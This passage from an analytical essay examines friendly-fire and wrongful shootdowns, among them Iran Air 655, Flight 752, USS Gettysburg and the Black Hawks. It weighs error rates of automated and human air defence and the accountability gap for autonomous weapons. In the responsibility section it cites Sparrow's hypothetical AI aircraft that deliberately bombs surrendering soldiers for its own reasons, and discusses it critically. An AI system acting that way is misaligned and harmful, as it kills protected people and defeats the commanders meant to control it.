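The Navy's investigation supports the claim that Aegis detected the aircraft climbing after take-off, but not that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Writers still often use this case to show people overruling a machine that was right. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off.

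The Mode III reply was consistent with an airliner but did not prove the track was one, because Iranian military aircraft used Mode III too. A person could have worked out from Aegis's measurements that the aircraft was probably civilian, but Aegis did not make that inference itself.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 report the captain would still have faced an unknown aircraft heading straight for him and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty believed the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone.

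A climbing aircraft can still attack, as Crowe says, but the correct altitude could have changed the captain's mind because he was still weighing the evidence. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, then held off because his crew had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter.

The crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, were watching the same aircraft. One of them judged it to be an Iranian pilgrim flight, and the ship's captain judged it no threat. Their task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for them, but they reached the right answer from ordinary cues such as altitude, the lack of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done. The published timeline does not show anyone passing these judgements to Vincennes.

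Without the tapes, the crew's version might have become the official history. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that both statements were wrong. He recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF unit follow the selected track. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators.

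### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Outsiders have no such tapes for Flight 752. On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at the airliner a few minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked US forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. It denied responsibility for three days before admitting that the unit had shot the aircraft down.

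Iran's civil aviation authority said in its 2021 final report that the crew had moved their mobile launcher and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by about 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. Procedure required him not to fire without permission, but he fired anyway.

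A launcher that is misaligned with north can still hit its target, because its radar and missiles share the same error. The misalignment would have affected only the operator's idea of where the aircraft had come from. Iran's explanation is therefore technically plausible, but it does not explain why the operator ignored other evidence. The aircraft was climbing on a normal departure route, and its civil transponder was working.

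The account also depends on the Revolutionary Guard, which fired the missiles and controlled the launcher, the operator and any recordings. The civil investigators had to rely largely on what the military told them. A Canadian forensic team concluded in 2021 that the operator had probably acted on his own and found no evidence of a planned attack, but it criticised Iran for not supporting its explanation with evidence. The misalignment and the failed message are therefore Iran's claims, though the missile strike itself is undisputed.

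### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The two airmen in one jet ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times.

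The Navy released its investigation a year later. Its press summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not do enough to correct one another. The summary leaves out the faulty equipment that the investigators also found. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times describe these problems:

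- The ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently. A new watch had just taken over, and its members did not know about the fault, as The Washington Times (2025) reports.
- Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. It went down for about three hours that evening.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.
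- Planners had not sent the air-defence plan to every unit involved. Commanders then switched some jets from attack to defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain.

The crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. This belief and the IFF fault reinforced each other. Suppose ten friendly jets were in the air for every cruise missile, and that an unanswered IFF query is 50-to-1 evidence of a missile when IFF works and no evidence when it doesn't.

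| What the crew believe | Odds of a missile | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| IFF is broken and the jets are still out | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| IFF works and the jets are still out | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| IFF is broken and only one jet is out for every ten missiles | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| IFF works and only one jet is out for every ten missiles | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |

Correcting one mistake might not have been enough. With these invented numbers, a crew who learned of the IFF fault but still thought the jets had landed would have remained about 91% sure that they were looking at a missile.

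The investigators did not think the faults excused the decision. They found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly, and judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". They also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group, but had spent only seven of the preceding 45 days with the group.

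Attempts to stop the firing also failed. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes. Even a quick order might have come too late, because the two launches were about a minute apart.

Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too. By December 2025, the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives.

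### When pilots identify a target by eye

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Leveson, Allen and Storey examined the case in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, using the method that McCarthy later applied to the Tornado.

The helicopters were sending the wrong Mode I code because their pilots did not know that the no-fly zone had its own code. The helicopters should still have answered in the encrypted Mode IV. The lead F-15 pilot's display showed a correct reply for about a second and then none, which nobody has fully explained.

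The lead pilot then flew past the two helicopters to look at them and mistook them for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq used. They were Black Hawks carrying extra fuel tanks. The Air Force had trained him with pictures of Black Hawks taken from the ground, and none showed these tanks. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement.

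A radar plane was controlling both the fighters and the helicopters. One of its controllers knew the helicopters were in the zone but thought they were near the border, and nobody warned the fighters. The two groups of pilots could not talk to each other because their radios were on different frequencies and used different anti-jamming technology.

Commanders had written the rules of engagement to slow down such encounters. The rules required the lead pilot to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer on the radar plane and wait for approval, but he did neither. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, he had no urgent need to fire, since a slow helicopter posed little danger to an F-15.

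Much less is known about the loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six airmen survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested a missile battery. The Wall Street Journal then cited three people familiar with initial reports who said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the jets. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) says Air & Space Forces Magazine heard a similar account.

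TWZ could not confirm the Journal's report but thought the damage to one of the jets was consistent with it. Video shows the engagement in a bright blue sky, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), so daylight did not prevent the mistake. Nobody has said how close the Kuwaiti pilot was or whether he looked. If one pilot shot down all three jets, a single wrong belief was probably enough to cause every loss.

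Neither government appears to have published the results of an investigation. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that in September a Congressional Research Service tally listed the jets as friendly-fire losses. This confirms that their own side shot them down but does not explain why.

In a similar, more recent case, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) describes the jet as shot down, but *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) says it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The pilot is in good condition, and the investigation continues.

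### Where each error entered

| Case | Where the error entered | Who held authority to fire | Was a correct signal available? | Why nobody used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Identification: another aircraft's IFF reply, then a false report of descent | The captain, with his task force commander's agreement | Yes: a steady climb, and Mode III only in the main system | Advisers trusted spoken reports, and the large screens did not show altitude |
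| Flight 752 | Acquiring information: a misaligned launcher, by Iran's account | A command centre; the operator fired without its permission | Yes: a working civil transponder and a normal departure | Unclear; the operator's message did not reach the centre |
| USS Gettysburg | Identification: IFF and data-link faults, and a belief that the jets had landed | The captain | Yes: "multiple data points" | The new watch did not know about the IFF fault, and the crew had lost track of the wider situation |
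| Black Hawks | Identification: a wrong IFF code, an unexplained Mode IV failure and a mistaken look | An officer on the radar plane; the pilot fired without approval | Yes: a controller knew the helicopters were in the zone | Nobody told the fighters, and the pilots could not talk to one another |
| Kuwait F-15Es | Probably identification | Not public | Not public | Not public |

In the four cases with a published explanation, the weapons hit what the shooters aimed at, except for Gettysburg's second missile, so better aim would not have saved anyone.

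### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's trust in Patriot with the Navy's preference for human decisions on Aegis, and conclude that neither approach removes the risk. They cite Vincennes as a failure caused by a bias against automation.

The contrast between the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns is weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues themselves report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, so a person approved those engagements. The Vincennes crew first believed one electronic display over another, which is not a rejection of automation as such, and then believed their colleagues without checking any display.

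Gettysburg's crew fired a month after the comparison came out, and their mistake doesn't fit neatly on either side of it. They belonged to the Navy, the service that prefers human judgement, and their captain made the decision to fire. But the crew still depended on machines to identify the target, and the investigators found that the crew had wrongly assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working.

It is hard to say whether automatic fire would have done better. Software that fired only on descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655. Software that fired on any unknown aircraft that approached the ship and ignored warnings would have shot it down, probably sooner than the captain did, since he waited. On Gettysburg, an automatic mode would have received the same faulty IFF data. The crew's belief that the jets had landed would not have affected it, but it could not have responded to a voice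 on the radio.

### Manual authority as a safeguard

Giving a person the final decision protects against a wrong label only if that person has another way to identify the target. The captain of Vincennes could have checked a console a few feet away. Gettysburg's captain had fewer ways to check because several of his sources had degraded at once. The Iranian operator, if his government's account is true, had a display that showed the target's direction incorrectly and could not contact anyone who could correct it.

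The F-15 pilot and the Iranian operator both needed a second person's permission to fire, and both fired without it. They could do so because the requirement was only a procedure, which nothing in the weapon enforced. Patriot's later Weapon Safe control enforces the operator's consent, but a lock that required headquarters' approval would leave a crew unable to fire if it lost contact.

People sometimes stopped or avoided mistakes. The crew of Sides recognised an airliner, and Gettysburg's crew did not fire at the third jet. When the captain of Vincennes held fire at 20 nautical miles, he gained about a minute and a half. That was ample time to read the aircraft's altitude from a screen, but nobody on his air-defence team checked it, even though the altitude most clearly contradicted what they believed about the aircraft.

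## What the error rates can and cannot show

Case histories show how a shootdown happened, but not how often a given division of work produces one. In the best-known attempt to calculate a rate, Hawley counted 11 engagements by US Patriot batteries in the 2003 war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against allied jets, so 18% were fratricides. The arithmetic is correct, but Patriot's real error rate is still very uncertain.

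### Two wrong engagements out of 11

Eleven engagements are so few that luck could easily have produced a much higher or lower share. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, using a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Wilson's version works fairly well for small samples. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of engagements and *z* is 1.96, the limits are:

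(*p* + *z*² / 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

For two out of 11, the limits are about 5% and 48%. This range is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent engagements under the same conditions, but commanders changed the procedures after the Tornado's loss. Syms (2008), in *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts*, draws on a British catalogue of about 2,600 friendly-fire incidents and warns that a sample of fewer than about 30 events may be too small for statistical analysis.

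Luck also affected what counted as an error. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18C shootdown, the battery fired at a false track and the interceptor happened to hit the jet. If the jet had been elsewhere, the missile would have hit nothing and the fratricide rate would have been 9%, even though the crew and the machine would have made the same mistake.

### Errors per engagement and errors per flight

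The same two shootdowns give very different rates when combined with the Defense Science Board's figures for air traffic and Patriot units.

| Denominator | Shootdowns | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US batteries | 2 of 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Allied flights in the first 30 days | 2 of 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Allied flights up to 2 April, if spread evenly | 2 of about 19,000 | About 1 in 9,500 |
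| Possible pairings of a flight with a Patriot unit | 2 of about 2.5 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The third row leaves out flights after 2 April, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its approval. The last row multiplies 41,000 flights by about 60 units, which overstates the exposure because no unit could see every flight. Many flights never came within reach of any battery, so the risk to those that did was higher than in the second and third rows. The board's public summary doesn't give the number of flights that came within reach. The number of units is also uncertain, since the board counts up to 62 and the U.S. Army counts 54 batteries.

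A rate per engagement measures how often a battery that fires has chosen the wrong target. It depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the defended areas and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%. If Iraq had fired none, it would have been 100%. In all of these cases the risk per allied flight would have been 1 in 20,500, which is the more useful figure for planning flights near the batteries. A commander deciding whether to believe a "missile" label needs the rate per engagement.

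A battery that never fired would have a perfect record on the second measure, so missed attackers have to count as well. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) mentions two low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles and reports that Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information found Patriot could not handle such missiles. If those two count, Patriot failed against two attackers out of 11 instead of none out of nine. Counting them is debatable, since the batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles.

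### How often people hit their own side

The usual baseline for human fire is the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire caused 35 of 148 US combat deaths (24%) by the Office of Technology Assessment's count. This figure measures something different from Patriot's 18%. It is a share of US deaths, so it rises when the enemy kills fewer Americans. If Iraqi forces had killed 1,000 Americans instead of 113, the same 35 deaths would have been about 3% of the total.

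Changing the method or the denominator also changes the Gulf War figure:

| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Combat deaths, first count | 11 of 148 | 7% |
| Combat deaths, revised count | 35 of 148 | 24% |
| All deaths, apparently including accidents | 35 of 298 | 12% |
| Killed and wounded | 107 of 615 | 17% |
| Casualties that US forces inflicted on either side | 107 of about 20,000 | 0.5% |

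The Los Angeles Times article *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans* reports that the count of friendly-fire deaths tripled to 35 after investigators tested for traces of US munitions, including the radioactivity left by depleted-uranium shells. In *Friendly Fire*, Sa'adah (1992), an Army doctor, considers even 35 a minimum and points out that the Pentagon never said it had established the source of every casualty's wounds.

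The last row follows the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Introduction and Historical Perspective* (1992), which puts the rate "well under 1 percent". This approach has some merit because it compares mistakes with successful attacks. But Steinweg objects in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* that enemy casualties are hard to count and that many Iraqis died in bombing far from any American ground soldier. Sa'adah is harsher and calls such denominators "machines for the perpetual generation of dishonest reports".

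Writers also sometimes mix shares of deaths with shares of all casualties. CBS News compared friendly fire's share of soldiers' deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, about 1%, with a figure of 17% of deaths in the Gulf War. The 17% matches friendly fire's share of the killed and wounded together, not its share of deaths.

Before 1991, the usual estimate was that friendly fire caused less than 2% of casualties. Sa'adah traces this number to a 1915 French hospital survey that covered only artillery wounds. The general who published the survey thought its figure was far too low. Charles Shrader, whose 1982 study popularized the estimate in the US Army, later said it "wasn't by any means scientifically derived". Doctors who tried to trace every casualty in a Second World War campaign found much higher rates, 14% in New Georgia and Burma and 12% on Bougainville. Autopsies on Bougainville attributed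 24% of deaths to US weapons.

Historians still disagree about how many casualties friendly fire causes. The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025) quotes a book by Dermot Rooney, which cites a Canadian estimate that friendly artillery caused between 7% and 21% of Allied casualties in one 1945 operation. Rooney's own estimate is about 15%.

The figures for recent wars vary just as much. Salon (2009) reports that friendly fire caused 0.78% of US Army deaths in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. For the first six weeks of that war, Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) attribute 19 of 139 US deaths (14%) and six of 33 British deaths (18%) to friendly fire. The shares rise to 17% and 43% when deaths from accidents and from natural or unconfirmed causes are excluded. The Army credited training and technology for its low rate, but the kind of fighting had also changed. Roadside bombs, for example,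 add to total deaths without creating an opportunity for friendly fire.

Syms avoids this problem by dividing incidents by the number of days battalion-sized units spent in the field. British forces had 0.08 incidents per unit-day in the Falklands in 1982, 0.23 in Kuwait in 1991 and 0.07 in Iraq in 2003. A sample from Normandy in 1944 gave about 0.1. Syms concludes that the rate depends more on human factors than on technology.

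A closer human comparison for Patriot's 18% comes from exercises at the US Army's National Training Center, where vehicles fire lasers and computers record who hit whom. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, up to 10.9% of attempted engagements there were fratricidal under some conditions. If Patriot's true rate had also been 10.9%, the chance of two or more fratricides in 11 engagements would still have been about one in three. The 2003 record therefore can't show whether Patriot was better or worse than those tank crews.

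### What the records leave out

Incident records rarely include mistakes that somebody stopped. Gadsden and Outteridge distinguish near misses in which the shooter prepares to engage but recognises a friend at the last minute from those in which the shooter fires and misses. They note that people are less likely to admit to either than to an incident with victims. Hawley heard of "close calls" with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned credits air defenders' restraint with saving allied aircraft that year, but neither gives a number.

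Without those numbers, a shootdown record can't be used to judge the crew and the software separately. If one system mislabels 20 friendly aircraft and its crew stops 18 of the engagements, while another mislabels two and its crew stops neither, both records show two shootdowns.

Successful interceptions are also hard to count. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still reviewing the evidence on Patriot's 1991 performance eight years later, including two Army studies and an analysis by two MIT scientists. Even for 2003, the Army counts the ninth interception as a success, while the Defense Science Board calls it only probable.

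Friendly-fire statistics often exclude civilian deaths. The US Army's definition of fratricide covers only friendly personnel, so it excludes the 466 people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. Other countries' definitions differ on whether to include neutral victims and whether injury or equipment damage alone is enough. The reported toll of strikes on ground targets depends on who investigates, as with the school at Minab.

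Investigators also disagree about which errors to attribute to the machine and which to the crew. Gadsden and Outteridge report that each British board of inquiry chooses its own method. When researchers applied a single scheme to ten incidents, they recorded 200 contributing factors, of which 42 concerned communications or information, 25 misidentification and only five equipment or technology. The equipment count may understate the machine's role, because the analysts sorted the factors by judgement and a misleading display could fit several categories. The total also depends on how closely analysts examine each incident. Those ten incidents averaged 20 factors each, while Syms's much larger catalogue averages about 1.5 causes per incident.

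Later reporting can change how an incident is classified, as the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 shows. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treated a Patriot missile as the likely cause, although it mentioned a report that a fighter was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* then described new reporting that pointed to a Kuwaiti jet. Anyone who had listed the case as a machine error would have had to reclassify it as a human error.

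### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give each architecture the same attackers and the same friendly and civilian traffic. It would count missed attackers as well as wrongful engagements, and record the mistakes that crews or machines caught. It would also test the crew and the machine together, because a classifier's accuracy doesn't show what a tired operator will do with its labels.

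Such a test would need far more than 11 engagements. To have an 80% chance of telling an 18% error rate from a 9% one, at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 225 engagements for each architecture. To show with 95% confidence that a system shoots down fewer than one friendly flight in 20,500, they would need about 61,500 simulated flights without an error. They could save time by adding more attackers, but crews who see an attacker every few minutes stay more alert than crews on a quiet night.

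Instrumented exercises come closest to measuring error rates in ground combat. Automatic records show where everyone was and include shots that missed. Researchers can also interview both the shooter and the victim, and estimate which remedies would have worked. In a 1986 Rand study of 83 battles at the National Training Center, half of the vehicles that fired on friends could have avoided it if their crews had known where their sister units were, and only 16% would have needed an IFF device.

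Exercises distort error rates in their own ways. Gadsden and Outteridge note that organisers may make exercises deliberately confusing, that both sides may use the same vehicles, and that soldiers may be settling quarrels from the bar the night before.

For air defence, the best candidates are the Army's tests of new Patriot software with soldiers at the controls. One was the 2006 test in which Hawley's team saw mistaken engagements recur. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a later one that began at White Sands, New Mexico, in May 2012 and ended in January 2013. These tests examined the crew and the machine together, but the published accounts don't compare architectures on identical traffic.

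Hawley found that the testers in 2006 looked mainly at hardware and software and treated the operators' performance as secondary. The crews were also poorly trained for the new software, so a well-prepared unit may have a lower error rate than they did.

### Would the other architecture have avoided the error?

Supporters of automation often argue that a machine would have avoided the errors people made, as when the Vincennes crew believed that a climbing airliner was descending. Their opponents argue that people would have avoided the machine's errors, such as the label on the Tornado. Both can be right about their own examples without either architecture being safer. In this invented set of 1,000 encounters, people and machines each make ten errors:

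| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 980 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 0 |

The human and the machine each err in 1% of encounters, but never in the same ones. Someone who collects only the errors of one will therefore find that the other would have been right every time, even though their error rates are equal.

Lists of real cases are even less informative, because they seldom show what the alternative would have done. Software might or might not have spared Flight 655, depending on its rules. A person with time to look might have recognised the Tornado, but the Patriot's human crew accepted the system's label. A list of shootdowns also leaves out the ballistic missiles that a slower human process might have let through, and the airliners that crews like that of USS Sides correctly left alone.

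A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The Tornado's loss shows that an operator won't always catch a wrong label, and Flight 655 shows that a crew with accurate sensor data won't always use it. To learn which failure is more common, an armed force could run software alongside crews who make the decisions, without showing them its output, and record every disagreement, including those that end well. Recordings like the 1988 Aegis tapes could supply realistic traffic for such a trial, but learning how people would respond once the software advised them or fired for them would require live crews.

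## Who answers for a wrongful engagement

A commander could use a reliable error rate to estimate how many wrongful engagements will occur, but not to decide who should answer for each one. Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons could create an accountability gap, a wrongful harm for which it is unfair, or impossible in practice, to hold any person to account.

### The argument for a gap

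*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the argument about learning machines in general. It starts from a condition most people accept, that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who runs it within that specification takes over both control and responsibility. For example, someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

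Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the rover's route depended on data it collected after landing. Nobody had enough control over that route to deserve blame for it.

The philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war. His example is an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, for reasons of its own. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Combined with Matthias's condition, Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

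1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control.
2. The commander who deploys an autonomous weapon cannot foresee or control which targets it chooses.
3. The programmer did not intend the wrongful choice and could not predict it.
4. Nobody can punish a machine, so the machine cannot bear the responsibility.
5. It is wrong to use a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

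Sparrow bases the last premise on respect for the dead. He writes that someone must answer for killing even an enemy, and that the relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes real choices that no adult fully controls but understands too little to deserve punishment.

### How well the premises hold

The second premise doesn't distinguish between predicting a particular error and predicting that errors will happen. If 1% of a system's engagements are wrongful and a commander expects 200 engagements, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. The commander can therefore foresee that an engagement will probably go wrong without knowing which one. Similarly, if press accounts of Lavender are right, the Israeli officers who authorised its use knew that about one name in ten was wrong.

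This objection depends on somebody having measured the error rate. If nobody has tested the system in the conditions where it will be used, the commander is guessing at that rate. But the commander can still answer for choosing to use an untested weapon.

Programmers are a harder case. Sparrow accepts that negligent ones are to blame, and that if the makers disclose a limitation, responsibility passes to whoever uses the weapon anyway. A gap in responsibility therefore requires an error that careful testing would not have revealed. Such errors are most plausible in machines that keep learning in service because, as Matthias points out, learning by trial and error makes some errors unavoidable. Patriot was not such a machine in 2003, because engineers had written its classification rules. A model that stops learning before deployment falls between these two cases, since somebody chose the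 training images, ran the tests and decided that the results were good enough.

The fourth premise holds for present machines. Sparrow argues that punishment must make the offender suffer, and that a computer does not suffer when it is damaged. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* re-examines this objection for sophisticated robots, but even a good case for punishing them would not apply to a missile battery.

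Sparrow also limits his conclusion. He writes that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk of a stray shell when they fire. His problem arises as machines start to choose targets in a stronger sense. No known incident from 1988 to 2026 involves a machine like the one in his example. But he adds that a version of the problem remains when a person has the last word. If a computer wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile, is the pilot who relied on it responsible? That question fits the Patriot crews and the officers who approved the Minab strike much better than his example of a murderous robot does.

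### Commanders, states and accidents

Militaries usually reply that commanders answer for deploying a system whose limits they knew or should have known. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens go further and propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do, ensuring that somebody will answer. As Sparrow objects, that person may still suffer for something beyond their control, although a volunteer has less reason to complain than someone investigators pick afterwards.

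Criminal law doesn't fully support this reply. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. Software can't commit a crime, so if no person in the chain had a guilty mind, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for, however careless the deployment was.

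States are responsible for what their armed forces do, whoever is at fault. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes a state that breaks the rules liable to pay compensation "if the case demands", whether an officer or a program picked the target. But a state can pay without admitting fault or identifying who was responsible. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. The families had waited more than seven years and depended on their government to pursue the claim.

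No one is to blame for some harms, however the work is divided between humans and AI. Matthias gives the example of a remote-controlled Mars rover lost in a sandstorm, a loss that society bears. South Africa's military inquiry treated the Lohatla gun accident this way when it blamed a mechanical failure and ruled out negligence. But investigators can only call an accident blameless after looking for negligence, and an armed force that investigates itself has an interest in not finding any.

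### Intent and the duty to verify

Most wrongful engagements are mistakes, which makes them hard to prosecute as war crimes. The Rome Statute covers intentionally directing attacks against civilians, and an officer who mistakes a school for a barracks does not intend to attack civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court has generally read its own statute more narrowly. Neither court accepts negligence, in which a person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed.

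The duty to take precautions does not depend on intent. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it does not dispute that the duty is customary law, according to Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026). The same piece concludes that the attack on the Minab school almost certainly violated the duty. Such a violation makes the state responsible, but it is not in itself a war crime.

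Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In Bo's view, the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be difficult to argue that those who chose the target did not at least accept the risk of hitting civilians.

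This argument assumes too quickly that particular people knew what anyone could have seen. An officer who saw only a database entry and coordinates may not have been aware of any risk, whatever the satellite images showed. The case is stronger against a senior commander who bypassed a warning about old intelligence, if CNN's sources are right that some did. Just Security published a reply to critics of the war arguing that there is no indication the United States intended to attack a school, but a lack of intent would not rule out recklessness.

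Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) quotes a legal analyst, Orenstein, who considers Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice a more realistic basis for charging individuals. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the accused had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. However, the armed forces would have to bring the charge against their own people.

Relying on AI does not remove the duty to verify. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides verification into stages and argues that precautions apply at every one. Someone first decides which class of people or objects is a lawful target, how to sort potential targets, and which features to sort them by. The sorting comes next, followed by the search for each individual. Wolf uses Lavender as an example, without accepting the press account of it as fact.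 On that account, the duty applies not only to the officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, but also to the people who chose which data counted as signs of membership in an armed group and what score made someone a target, and who probably had more time to think.

Bo makes a similar argument about old data. Planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and whether it flags outdated ones, so failing to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

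Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the procedure that militaries use to select, approve and attack targets. They argue that when software identifies and nominates targets, it can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They reject the idea that software in this procedure is harmless because it only assists a person.

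Speed also affects what is "feasible". Checking each target for an hour may be impossible at 1,000 targets a day, but commanders choose that pace. If speed alone excused them from checking, an armed force could shrink its legal duties by buying faster software. The excuse is much stronger when the enemy sets the pace, as with a missile that will hit in 36 seconds.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

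*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite problem, in which too much blame falls on whoever was closest to the accident. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

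Certification rules can direct blame towards the operator from the start. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover fails, only the pilot can officially have failed. An armed force would put the supervisor of an automatic weapon in the same position if it certified the weapon because the supervisor had 11 seconds to veto its action.

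Elish doesn't think every automated system has this effect. In the 1980s, a radiation-therapy machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. She also studied mainly American public perceptions, not legal liability. Her theory is therefore most useful for the days after an accident, when the operator's mistake is easier to describe than the history of the design.

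An accountability gap and a crumple zone can occur in the same case. If a supervisor takes the blame for harm caused by a dangerous design, nobody answers for the design itself.

### Blame, crime and explanation

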